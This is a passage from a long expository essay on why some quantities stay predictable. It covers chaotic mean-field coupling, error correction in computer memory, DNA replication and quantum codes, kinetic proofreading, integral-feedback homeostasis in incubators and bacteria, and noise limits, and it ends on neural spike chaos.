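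In 1990, the physicist Kunihiko Kaneko found that chaotic units can also create a shared fluctuation themselves, without any outside influence. Kaneko, in *Remarks on the mean field dynamics of networks of chaotic elements*, gives the rule for each unit i as

xₙ₊₁(i) = (1 − ε)f(xₙ(i)) + εhₙ,

where f(x) = 1 − ax² is a chaotic rule, hₙ is the average of f(xₙ) over all N units, and ε is the strength of the coupling. When the coupling is weak, the units look unsynchronised, and one might expect the variance of h to fall as 1/N. It did so at first, but beyond a certain number of units it stayed constant.

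To see why, suppose h were constant. Each unit would then follow its own chaotic rule with a fixed push, and the units would settle into a stable distribution. Kaneko calculated this distribution for different values of h, along with the new average each would produce. For h to stay constant, the new average must equal h, and a small change in h must produce a smaller change in the new average, because otherwise small departures grow.

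The second condition fails for f(x) = 1 − ax² because chaotic values of a lie close to "windows", narrow ranges of a in which the motion is periodic. A slight change in h has much the same effect as a change in a, so it can move the units into or out of a window and greatly change their distribution.

Tanzi (2022), in *Mean-Field Coupled Systems and Self-Consistent Transfer Operators*, recounts an explanation published in 1994. Even with infinitely many units, their distribution may keep changing, in a cycle or a more complicated way, and the average changes with it. Adding units to a finite system keeps its average closer to this changing value, so the law of large numbers still holds in a sense, but the average doesn't approach a constant.

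The path of the average can be about as hard to predict as the path of a single unit. Kaneko also studied the tent map, f, whose graph is two straight lines, one rising and one falling. In one state of the system, 50,000 units stay close together and are usually all on the same line. The average of f(x) then equals f of the average, so on most steps the average follows the same chaotic rule as a single uncoupled unit, and errors in the average grow just as fast.

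In other cases the average does settle. Kaneko found that the variance fell as 1/N when the tent map was steeper or the coupling weaker. Tanzi reports a proof from 2000 about weakly coupled units that stretch distances everywhere. If a population of these units starts with a smooth enough distribution, it approaches a single equilibrium exponentially fast. Ahmad and Tanzi showed that errors in the average die out for the same kind of population.

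Noise can also make the average settle. When Kaneko added enough independent noise to each unit of the original system, the variance of the average fell as 1/N again. With less noise, it still fell as N grew, but more slowly.

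## DNA and computer memory: error correction

A photo on a computer will probably look the same in a year, and a bacterium's descendants will carry almost exactly the same genes after hundreds of generations. Unlike the energy of a gas, the photo and the genes are not protected by a conservation law. Heat keeps jostling the atoms that store them, and the same hardware could have stored any other photo equally well. The information therefore lasts only if something keeps undoing the disturbances.

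### One memory cell

The simplest memory cell stores one *bit*, a 0 or a 1. It works like a ball that can sit in either of two valleys separated by a hill. The left valley means 0 and the right means 1. In a magnetic memory, the two valleys are opposite directions of magnetisation. Heat shakes the ball, but the slope and friction bring it back towards the bottom of its valley. Small disturbances therefore shrink, whereas in a chaotic system they grow. The ball's exact position soon becomes unpredictable, but we can still predict which valley it is in.

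Occasionally, heat pushes the ball over the hill. The average time before this happens is roughly

τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/kT),

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, kT is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, and τ₀ is about a nanosecond for a typical magnetic cell. A barrier of 40 kT gives an average of 7.5 years, and a barrier of 60 kT gives 3.6 billion years. Making the barrier half as high again multiplies the time by about 500 million.

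A gigabyte of memory has 8 billion cells, though, so one of them would flip about every 0.03 seconds with barriers of 40 kT, or about every five months with barriers of 60 kT. Designers can't keep raising the barrier, because a higher barrier makes it harder to write new data.

A barrier also can't repair an error. Once the ball has crossed, the new valley holds it as firmly as the old one did, and nothing in the cell records where it started. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) calculated how such a memory becomes less reliable over time. If a cell flips with probability ε in each cycle, the chance that it holds the right value after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. With ε at 1 percent, the chance is 99 percent after one cycle, 57 percent after 100, and barely above 50 percent after 500.

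### Three copies and a vote

One remedy is to store three copies of the bit and go by the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Voting therefore changes the error rate according to

p → 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.01, the new error rate is 0.000298, or about 1 in 3,400.

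Extra copies help little unless votes happen often enough to repair errors before they accumulate. Suppose each of three copies flips with a probability of 1 percent per cycle, and the only vote comes after 100 cycles. Each copy then has a 43 percent chance of being wrong, and the majority value has a 40 percent chance. If a perfect voting gate instead resets all three copies to the majority value after every cycle, the final value has only a 3 percent chance of being wrong. Gács (1986) likewise argues that information in a computer decays wherever it is stored and needs active maintenance.

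### When the voting gate also fails

Voting gates are made of unreliable parts too. Suppose a gate gives the opposite of the majority value with probability ε. Its output is then wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. The new error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

To see whether repeated voting can preserve a bit, let x be the memory's advantage over a coin toss, so that p = ½ − x. Substituting this into the formula shows that each round changes the advantage according to

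x → (1 − 2ε)(3x/2 − 2x³).

When x is small, the x³ term is negligible, so voting multiplies the advantage by about 3/2, and the gate's failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if (3/2)(1 − 2ε) exceeds 1, which requires ε to be less than 1/6. For larger x, the x³ term makes voting's multiplier smaller. So if ε is 1/6 or more, the advantage always shrinks towards zero, and the memory eventually loses the bit.

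Below the threshold, the error rate settles at ½[1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))], where ε is the gate's failure rate. This is about 1.03 percent for a gate that fails 1 percent of the time. For one that fails 16 percent of the time, it is 38 percent, so the memory keeps a weak trace of the bit. At a failure rate of 17 percent, the trace disappears.

This calculation assumes that the three inputs to every vote are independent. Three cells that keep voting among themselves soon break this assumption because they share earlier errors. In the 1952 lectures, published in 1956, von Neumann solved this by sending each bit along a bundle of many lines. The bit is 1 if nearly all the lines are on and 0 if nearly all are off. A "restoring organ" shuffles the lines, feeds them in groups of three into majority gates, and produces a new bundle of the same size.

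The bundle loses its bit only if a large share of the lines go wrong together, which quickly becomes less likely as the bundle grows. If each line is independently wrong 1.03 percent of the time, most lines in a bundle of 9 will be wrong about once in 70 million readings. In a bundle of 19, this happens about once in 10¹⁵ readings.

Computing reliably is harder than storing information reliably, because the inputs to a calculation can legitimately differ, and then errors add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann's first design for a complete machine used single lines and needed ε to be below 0.73 percent. It was also impractical, because each extra step in the calculation roughly tripled the number of parts. Using bundles of lines avoided this growth and showed that a machine can be much more reliable than any of its parts.

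According to Evans and Schulman's *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (2003), Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that the exact noise limit is 1/6 for circuits of three-input gates in which each output feeds only one other gate. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit rises to 7/30, or about 23 percent.

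### How cells copy DNA

DNA stores information in a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, on two paired strands. A pairs with T, and C pairs with G, so each strand determines the other. Before a cell divides, the strands separate and an enzyme called DNA polymerase builds a new partner for each.

With two strands, a mismatched pair reveals an error, but there is no majority to show which letter is right. Cells get around this by treating the old strand as correct. They copy DNA in three steps:

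1. **Base selection.** The polymerase adds the letter that pairs with the one on the old strand. A correct pair fits the enzyme's active site much better than a wrong one. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae as a Model System for Eukaryotic Cell Biology* gives an error rate of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 letters at this step.
2. **Proofreading.** A mismatch at the end of the new strand slows the polymerase down. This gives the end of the strand time to move to a second site on the enzyme, which cuts off the last letter so that the polymerase can try again. According to *Fidelity of DNA replication*, proofreading reduces errors by a factor of 10 to 1,000.
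3. **Mismatch repair.** After the polymerase has moved on, other proteins search for mismatched pairs. They remove a stretch of the new strand around the mismatch, and a polymerase fills the gap by copying the old strand again.

A human cell has to copy about 12.8 billion letters, counting both strands. The table follows the estimates in *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*.

| After this step | Errors per letter | Errors per human cell division |
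|---|---|---|
| Base selection | 1 in 100,000 | About 128,000 |
| Proofreading | 1 in 10 million | About 1,280 |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 |

Researchers can check how much each step contributes by disabling it. In *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli*, Jago, Green and colleagues (2026) pooled 117,807 *E. coli* mutations from 32 experiments. Strains without mismatch repair mutated about 120 times as fast as normal, and strains without proofreading about 4,000 times as fast. The second figure is higher than the usual estimates for proofreading alone, probably because the extra errors overwhelm mismatch repair.

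*Mutational features of chromids and chromosomes in Pseudoalteromonas* directly measured the error rate after the first two steps, in marine bacteria without mismatch repair. The rate was 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per division, close to the table's 1 in 10 million. *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Dettman, Sztepanacz and Kassen, 2016) found a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ in a different bacterium with all three steps working.

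### A summary billions of letters long

These low error rates make a huge amount of detail predictable. After 1,000 successive cell divisions, a forecaster who predicts that every letter will stay the same will be wrong about roughly one letter in 10 million. One who knows only how common each letter is would be wrong about most of them. The genome in a human cell has 6.4 billion letter pairs, or about 1.6 gigabytes of data, while a gas that has settled down can be described with only three numbers. Almost none of the genome's information is in conserved quantities like these, although Wentworth expects most surviving information to be.

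The prediction that the whole human genome will stay exactly the same fails much sooner, because each cell division adds about one new error. Microbes have shorter genomes and make fewer errors per copy. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* gives a rate of 0.003 to 0.004 mutations per copy of the genome, so a typical microbe copies its genome about 300 times before a mutation occurs.

### Why kinetic proofreading needs energy

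Enzymes often have to choose between a right molecule and a similar wrong one that binds less tightly. If the enzyme relies on this difference only once, the share of errors can't be lower than

f₀ = exp(−ΔG/RT),

where ΔG is the difference in energy and RT is the equivalent of kT for a mole of molecules. *Thermodynamic constraints* (1980) gives this as the general limit when there is no error correction. A difference of 4.6 kT per molecule, for example, allows one error in 100 at best.

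In 1974, John Hopfield described a way past this limit in *Kinetic Proofreading*, and Jacques Ninio independently proposed a similar scheme a year later. The enzyme uses the same energy difference twice. A molecule first binds to the enzyme, and most of the wrong ones fall off. The enzyme then uses fuel, usually a molecule of ATP, to push the remaining ones into a high-energy state, a step that almost never reverses. From there, a molecule can either become part of the finished product or leave by a separate route, and the wrong ones are again much more likely to leave. The share of errors can therefore fall to f₀², or one in 10,000 in the example.

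The process needs fuel to run in one direction. Without it, the system would be at equilibrium, where every step runs backwards as often as forwards. Wrong molecules would enter the high-energy state through the exit and bypass the first test. The number of molecules in each state would depend only on the states' energies, however many steps lay between them, so the share of errors would go back up to f₀.

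Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976), in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, tested the idea by measuring how much ATP an enzyme used. The enzyme attaches isoleucine, one of the building blocks of proteins, to the molecule that carries it to the cell's protein-making machinery. It must avoid valine, which is almost identical but has one fewer carbon atom. An enzyme that never discarded anything would use one ATP per finished product, whichever building block it attached. This enzyme used 1.5 ATP per finished product for isoleucine and 270 for valine.

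The second test therefore passed two-thirds of the isoleucine but only one in 270 of the valine, which reduced errors 180-fold. Earlier measurements had shown that the first test passed isoleucine about 100 times as readily as valine. With equal amounts of both available, the two tests together would allow about one error in 18,000. The second test uses only about half an extra ATP per correct product, nearly all of it on isoleucine that the enzyme discards by mistake, because so little valine passes the first test.

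A system can sometimes become more accurate without using more time or energy. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed, accuracy and energy use must trade off only near the limits of what a system can do, but it also finds that real proofreading systems work close to those limits.

### Larger quantum codes with fewer errors

Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Reading a qubit generally destroys the combination, so a quantum memory can't read several copies and take the majority value. Engineers instead spread one *logical qubit* over many physical ones and repeatedly check how groups of them are related, which reveals errors without revealing the stored value.

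The *distance* d of a code is the smallest number of physical errors that can change one valid stored value into another without being detected. A code can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, so one at distance 3 and two at distance 5. But a larger code also has more parts that can fail, so there is a threshold p_th, as with von Neumann's gates. If the physical error rate p is below p_th, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), so increasing the distance by two divides that rate by about p_th/p. Above the threshold, larger codes have higher logical error rates.

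In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested this on Helios, a Quantinuum computer that uses electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. In each run, they stored a logical qubit, carried out 20 rounds of checks, and then read the result.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
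| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each step up in distance reduced errors about 12-fold on average. The last figure is based on only three failures, so it could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 in a million. Hughes reports it as a record low in *A new record in quantum error correction* (2026). For comparison, Google Quantum AI's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported a 2.14-fold reduction per step and an error rate of 0.143 percent per round at distance 7, for a different code on superconducting circuits.

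### How stored values get lost

Correlated errors limit what any code can do, just as shared weather limits how far averaging can steady a population. Suppose each of three copies is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but one time in 1,000 a power surge corrupts all three. The majority is then wrong about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as with independent errors. Adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1 percent.

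In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, the Google team ran a simpler code, which protects against only one type of error at a time, at distances of up to 29. The error rate at first fell 8.4-fold with each step up in distance, but beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the rate levelled off at around one in 10 billion per cycle. In 5.5 hours of running time, six bursts of errors each hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once. The team did not know what caused them.

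The theorem behind quantum error correction assumes that such bursts don't occur. As Preskill (2026) explains in *Quantum error correction gets real*, the theorem requires that the chance of any particular r operations all failing be at most εʳ, where ε is the strength of the noise. If ε is below a fixed threshold, error correction can make a quantum computation of any length as reliable as desired.

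Repair also needs a continuing supply of energy. Repair turns both right and wrong values into right ones, but the microscopic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. The record of each error must therefore go elsewhere, usually into the surroundings as heat. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Quantum computers similarly need a supply of fresh qubits to carry away the record of errors.

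An energy barrier can keep a bit from flipping without using power, but it can't correct a bit that has already flipped. The main memory of most computers stores bits as electric charge that leaks away, so circuits have to read and rewrite every memory cell many times a second. If the power fails, the data soon disappear. When an organism dies, its cells stop repairing their DNA, which gradually breaks down.

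An error can also become permanent if the cell copies it before repairing it. Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time monitoring of replication errors' fate*, followed more than 20,000 copying errors in living *E. coli* and found that many mutations came from errors that the repair proteins had detected but not fixed in time. In this bacterium, the old strand carries chemical tags that the new strand lacks at first. Once the new strand has them too, the proteins can't distinguish the original letter from the error. At the next division, the strand with the wrong letter gets a matching partner, which leaves no mismatch to detect, and the cell's descendants copy the wrong letter as accurately as any other.

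Even perfect error correction protects only the encoded values. A biologist can predict the letters of a bacterium's genome many generations ahead, but not how the DNA molecule will be coiled a second from now. Error correction also requires a limited set of permitted values. A voltage slightly above the level for 0 is almost certainly a 0 with some noise, so a circuit can safely reset it. A body temperature of 37.2°C could be a small error or the correct value at that moment, and keeping such continuous quantities steady requires a different mechanism.

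## Living cells and bodies: homeostasis

A person's core temperature stays near 37°C in summer and winter. The body keeps it there by feedback, responding to a rise or fall in ways that push the temperature back.

### How integral feedback cancels a disturbance

Suppose an incubator's heater runs at the power that normally keeps it at 37°C, and let e be the deviation from that temperature. A deviation shrinks by itself at a rate a, because a warmer incubator loses more heat to the room and a cooler one loses less. A cold draught then starts to change the temperature at a steady rate d, so

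de/dt = −ae + d.

If a is 2 per hour and d is −4°C per hour, the incubator cools until it is 2°C too cold and stays there.

A *proportional* controller adds heat in proportion to the current deviation, which contributes a term −pe. The incubator then settles at e = d/(a + p). With p = 2 per hour, it ends up 1°C too cold. A larger p shrinks the error but can't remove it, because the controller adds heat only while the incubator is too cold.

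An *integral* controller keeps a running total z of all past deviations and sets the heat according to that total:

dz/dt = e
de/dt = −ae − kz + d.

In a steady state, z has stopped changing, so e must be zero. The second equation then gives z = d/k, the total needed to cancel the draught. This works for any constant d, and the engineer doesn't have to know d in advance.

With k equal to 1, the solution is e = −4te^(−t), where t is the time in hours. The incubator is about 1.5°C too cold after one hour, 0.6°C after three and 0.06°C after six. Doubling the draught doubles the dip, but the temperature still returns to 37°C. A forecaster can therefore predict tomorrow's temperature without knowing how strong the draught is. This prediction requires the disturbance to be constant, or nearly so. If d became more negative by 0.5°C per hour every hour, the incubator would stay 0.5°C too cold.

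Industrial controllers often combine proportional and integral feedback with a third kind that responds to how fast the error is changing. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that only the integral part removes the error completely, an old theorem of control theory.

### How bacteria get used to a chemical

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it travels further toward higher concentrations than away from them. Once the concentration stops changing, the tumbling frequency returns to its earlier level, which biologists call *adaptation*. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that without adaptation, a high background concentration would swamp the bacterium's response to small changes. With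 adaptation, *E. coli* can follow gradients over a 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

Receptors on the cell's surface switch between an active state, which causes tumbling, and an inactive one. An attractant such as aspartate makes them active less often, while small chemical tags called methyl groups have the opposite effect. The enzyme CheR attaches these tags, and the enzyme CheB removes them. To adapt exactly, the cell has to add just enough tags to cancel the aspartate's effect.

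Earlier models achieved this only if the amounts and reaction rates of the enzymes had precisely the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. They assumed that CheR always works at its top speed V_R, and that CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In the simplest version, only tagged receptors can be active. If M is the number of tagged receptors and A the number of active ones, then

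dM/dt = V_R − V_B A/(K + A),

where V_B is CheB's top speed and K is the activity at which CheB works at half that speed. M stops changing only when

A = K V_R/(V_B − V_R).

The aspartate concentration does not appear in this formula, so the steady activity is the same at every concentration.

For example, if V_B is three times V_R, the steady activity is K/2. If aspartate suddenly halves the chance that a tagged receptor is active, A drops to K/4. CheB then removes tags at only 60 percent of the rate at which CheR adds them, so the number of tagged receptors grows until it has doubled and A is back at K/2.

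The same formula predicts that a cell with twice as much CheR would have a steady activity of 2K, four times as high. That cell would tumble at a different frequency, but it would still return to that frequency after a dose of aspartate. Barkai and Leibler also simulated a more detailed model and randomly doubled or halved every parameter in it. In more than 80 percent of the altered versions, the activity returned to within 15 percent of its earlier level, but the time it took varied widely.

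In 1999, Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, tested the prediction in living bacteria. They changed the amounts of the proteins, added aspartate and measured tumbling by video. They measured precision as the steady tumbling frequency without aspartate divided by the frequency after adaptation, so 1 means exact adaptation.

| Change to the bacteria | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time | Precision |
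|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 minutes | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| 0.4 times the usual CheB | 0.66 | 7 minutes | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| 12 times the usual CheB | 0.14 | 15 minutes | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| No CheZ, a protein that switches off the tumbling signal | 1.6 | 10 minutes | 1.10 ± 0.14 |
| About 5 times the usual amount of six of the proteins | 0.30 | 3 minutes | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

They also varied CheR about a hundredfold. As CheR rose from 0.4 to 6 times the usual amount, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1 minute and the tumbling frequency roughly tripled. The precision stayed at 1 within experimental error, though individual values in the CheR data that Biocircuits replots range from about 0.82 to 1.16.

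In another experiment, Alon and colleagues used a version of CheB that lacks the part that receives a chemical signal from active receptors. The bacteria still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. The signal normally speeds up CheB, and many biologists had thought that this loop was responsible for exact adaptation. The result fits the Barkai–Leibler mechanism, which requires only that CheB act on active receptors.

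Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that the Barkai–Leibler model contains integral feedback. The number of tagged receptors acts as z because it rises when activity is below the steady level and falls when activity is above it. Yi and colleagues proposed that integral feedback explains adaptation in the real bacterium, and argued that any mechanism that adapts exactly without fine-tuning needs some form of it. Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, describe the equivalence between such adaptation and integral feedback as well known for a large class of nonlinear systems.

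Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that the real bacterium adapts less exactly as the attractant concentration rises. Some loss of precision is expected, because each receptor has room for only a few tags, so the running total can't grow forever. A single cell's tumbling frequency also fluctuates so much that researchers have to average it over several hundred seconds to find a steady value. Alon and colleagues averaged over hundreds of cells, so their result describes the average frequency and not the behaviour of any one bacterium.

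### Building an integral controller from molecules

In 2019, Mustafa Khammash's group at ETH Zurich reported building an integral controller into living *E. coli*. It uses two kinds of molecule that bind and inactivate each other in pairs. The cell makes the first kind at a constant rate μ and the second at a rate θx, where x is the amount of the regulated protein. Each pairing removes one molecule of each kind, so the difference between their numbers changes at a rate μ − θx. The difference can be steady only if x = μ/θ, whatever else affects the protein. The group also proved that in noisy single cells, any controller that guarantees exact adaptation for an unknown network must contain a pairing of this kind.

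A growing cell dilutes both kinds of molecule, so the stored difference between them gradually shrinks and the controller holds the regulated protein slightly off its target. This error is smaller if the pairing and the other reactions are fast compared with growth.

### How bacteria correct their size

Bacteria such as *E. coli* grow exponentially and divide in half. If every cell divided a fixed time after birth, just long enough to double in size, a cell born 40 percent too large would have daughters also born 40 percent too large. *Towards a synthetic cell cycle* calls this rule a "timer" and contrasts it with a "sizer", in which cells divide when they reach a fixed size and so correct any deviation in one generation.

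*E. coli* seems to follow an intermediate rule, the "adder". *Different Amounts of DNA in Newborn Cells of Escherichia coli* describes measurements by Suckjoon Jun and colleagues on large numbers of single cells. In a given growth medium, cells grew by the same amount between birth and division, however large they were at birth. If a cell has size v at birth and adds an amount Δ, each daughter starts with size

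v′ = (v + Δ)/2, so v′ − Δ = (v − Δ)/2.

The deviation from Δ therefore halves in every generation. If Δ is 1, a cell born at size 1.4 has daughters of 1.2, granddaughters of 1.1 and great-granddaughters of 1.05. After five generations, about 3 percent of the original deviation is left.

If the amount added varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent, sizes at birth settle to a standard deviation of about 6 percent (10/√3). Under the timer rule, random errors would accumulate from one generation to the next without limit.

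With the adder, too, an ancestor's size no longer helps predict the size of its descendants after several generations, so the forecast approaches the baseline, as it does in a mixing system. But here the baseline is a narrow range around Δ, so the baseline forecast is accurate.

Unlike integral feedback, the adder doesn't cancel the effect of a lasting change. *A Generalized Adder mechanism for Cell Size Homeostasis* notes that the amount added, Δ, depends on growth conditions. If a new medium raises Δ by 20 percent, the size at birth eventually rises by 20 percent too.

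The evidence for the adder comes mainly from averages. *Cell size control in bacteria is modulated through extrinsic noise* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether the full distributions of size and growth fit such simple rules. Sampling can matter too, because following one line of descent gives different statistics from measuring a whole growing population.

### Noise that feedback can't remove

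Cells make and destroy molecules one at a time, at random moments. Without feedback, a protein that averages 100 copies typically fluctuates by √100, or 10 copies. Modi, Dey and Singh (2021), in *Noise suppression in stochastic genetic circuits using PID controllers*, found that integral feedback has no effect on the noise from random protein production. Proportional feedback reduces this noise, but also makes the protein respond less to signals meant to change its level.

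The incubator shows how integral feedback can remove a constant disturbance without reducing random noise. Suppose the engineer raises k from 1 to 5. If the draught strengthens and weakens once a day, the temperature swings are 89 percent smaller than with no controller. If it does so every 2.8 hours, the swings are 50 percent larger than with no controller, because the extra heat arrives too late and adds to the next warm spell. For noise that contains all frequencies equally, the reductions at some frequencies exactly cancel the increases at others, so the variance of the temperature is the same for every k.

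A better controller could reduce the noise, but only up to a point. *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations* (Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson, 2010) considers a cell that regulates its number of X molecules. The controller detects X only through signal molecules, which the cell makes at random and at a rate proportional to the amount of X. The controller is otherwise ideal. It uses the whole history of the signal and adjusts the production of X immediately, but it still can't measure the amount of X exactly. Lestas and colleagues compare the problem to judging the brightness of a weak light by counting photons. Counting for longer gives a better estimate only if the brightness stays the same during the count.

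If the cell makes r signal molecules for every molecule of X, the variance of X is at least

2/(1 + √(1 + 4r))

times what it would be without feedback. One signal per molecule can reduce the standard deviation to 79 percent at best. Halving it takes at least 12 signals per molecule, reducing it to a quarter takes 240, and reducing it to a tenth takes 9,900. When r is large, the smallest possible standard deviation falls as the fourth root of r, so each further halving takes 16 times as many signals. The limit is less severe if the cell can process the information in an ideal way before sending the signal. Each halving then takes about four times as many.

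Some cells do make this many control molecules. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves separately from the chromosome. If a cell has too few copies when it divides, one daughter may get none. Lestas and colleagues report that in most plasmids that control their copy number, the control genes are read tens of thousands of times per cell cycle. A signal loses more information when it passes through a chain of molecules, so a five-step chain needs at least 25 times as many molecules as a single step to control X equally well.

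Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, derive a different limit, for small fluctuations around a single steady state. They compare a network with feedback to the same network without it, and find that

(variance ratio) × (response time ratio)/(sensitivity ratio)² > ½.

Sensitivity means how much the output changes when the input does. Feedback that leaves sensitivity and speed unchanged can at most halve the variance. Cutting the variance to a tenth without losing sensitivity makes the response at least five times slower. Kong and Liu derived the formula for networks of two components, and simulations of networks with ten components gave the same limit.

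### Where the variation goes

Reducing the noise in one kind of molecule can increase it in another. Ripsman, Kell and Hilfinger (2025), in *Using stationary information flows to prove kinetic uncertainty relations*, proved this for a broad class of networks. Let F be the variance of a molecule's copy number divided by its mean, which is 1 without feedback, and let τ be the molecule's average lifetime. For two molecules that regulate each other,

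(F₁ − 1)/τ₁ + (F₂ − 1)/τ₂ ≥ 0.

If both molecules have the same lifetime and feedback halves the variance of the first, so that F₁ is 0.5, F₂ must be at least 1.5. If the second molecule lasts only a tenth as long as the first, F₂ can be as low as 1.05. In larger networks, all the molecules except one could in principle fluctuate less than they would without feedback.

The proof assumes that each reaction changes the number of only one kind of molecule, and that no molecule directly affects its own production. It therefore doesn't cover proteins that join into complexes. Where the assumptions hold, strong fluctuations in one molecule may keep another molecule steady, as Ripsman and colleagues point out. This undermines the common assumption that such fluctuations are a sign of poor control.

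Body temperature shows the same transfer. Hard exercise can produce about 700 watts more heat than resting. If a 70-kilogram person kept all of that extra heat, their temperature would rise by about 10°C in an hour. Instead, core temperature usually rises by only a degree or two, because the body sweats and widens blood vessels in the skin. The widening can raise blood flow there from less than half a litre per minute to more than six. Evaporating one litre of sweat removes about 2.4 million joules, so a little over a litre an hour is enough to remove the extra heat. The remaining rise in core temperature suggests that the control is closer to proportional than to integral, and sweating does increase roughly in proportion to that rise.

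Regulation therefore makes a quantity easy to forecast but a poor record of what has happened to the system. You can tell little from someone's oral temperature about whether they spent the day in a cool office or a hot kitchen, but much more from their sweating and skin blood flow. In the incubator, the temperature eventually carries no information about a constant draught, while the heater's extra output exactly equals the draught's strength.

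### How regulation fails

A controller can run out of capacity. Suppose the incubator's heater can offset at most 3°C per hour of cooling. It cancels any constant draught up to that strength, but a draught that cools the incubator by 4°C per hour leaves it 0.5°C too cold, and stronger draughts cool it further. Likewise, in hot, humid air, sweat evaporates too slowly to remove enough heat, and core temperature can climb to dangerous levels even when a person is sweating as much as they can.

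Delays cause another kind of failure. If the incubator's controller acts on old readings, it keeps heating after the temperature has recovered, then overcorrects in the other direction. With k equal to 5, these swings grow if the delay is longer than about 27 minutes. With k equal to 1, they die out for delays of up to about 2.7 hours, but the controller corrects errors more slowly. Something similar happens in some people with heart failure. Their blood takes longer to travel from the lungs to the sensors that control breathing, and their breathing repeatedly becomes deeper and then shallower.

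A faulty sensor can be harder to notice, because the controller keeps the sensor's reading steady rather than the quantity itself. If an incubator set to 37°C has a thermometer that reads 1°C too low, it will settle at 38°C but display 37°C. Changing the amount of CheR has a comparable effect in *E. coli*. The cell's tumbling frequency still returns to a steady value just as precisely, but that value is different.

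A steady quantity may also give little warning that its regulation is about to fail. In the years before type 2 diabetes, tissues often respond less and less to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. The pancreas compensates by releasing more insulin, so blood sugar can stay close to normal for a long time. It rises markedly only when the pancreas can no longer keep up. A doctor who measured insulin as well as blood sugar could detect the weakening response much earlier.

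## Human preferences: from firing neurons to stable choices

Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years will probably order it again tomorrow, although nobody can predict which of their neurons will fire when they do. A feedback loop keeps body temperature steady, but no known loop does the same for a taste for coffee, so we have to measure how long such tastes last and how well they predict choices.

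### One extra spike in the cortex

Neurons signal with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that responds to its whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the third round would contain about 22,000 extra spikes. Some neurons inhibit others, which keeps the total activity within bounds, but the pattern of spikes still changes.

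London and colleagues calculate that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to what the whiskers touch. With this much variation, precise spike times carry information unreliably unless many spikes arrive together and cause a large, fast jump in voltage. Such jumps were very rare in the recordings. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably uses mainly a *rate code*, in which the number of spikes over a period carries the information. A firing rate is a macrovariable because many different spike patterns have the same rate.

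In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to make single neurons fire a few extra spikes in awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 percent of the other neurons they recorded fired more, and fewer than 1 percent fired less. The response grew roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of added spikes, so doubling the added spikes raised it by only about 23 percent. A computer could often identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others, but this information faded soon after the stimulation ended.

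These experiments show that a tiny disturbance spreads quickly, but not that it keeps growing exponentially. Testing that directly would require running the same brain twice from almost the same state, which is possible only in a simulation. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, simulated networks in which excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, so that neurons fire irregularly, and found that the networks were chaotic. With each spike a neuron fired, a forecaster lost on the order of one bit of information, much as the doubling map loses one binary digit per step. Spikes in sensory areas carry about one bit each, so a precise spike pattern could preserve information about a stimulus only briefly.

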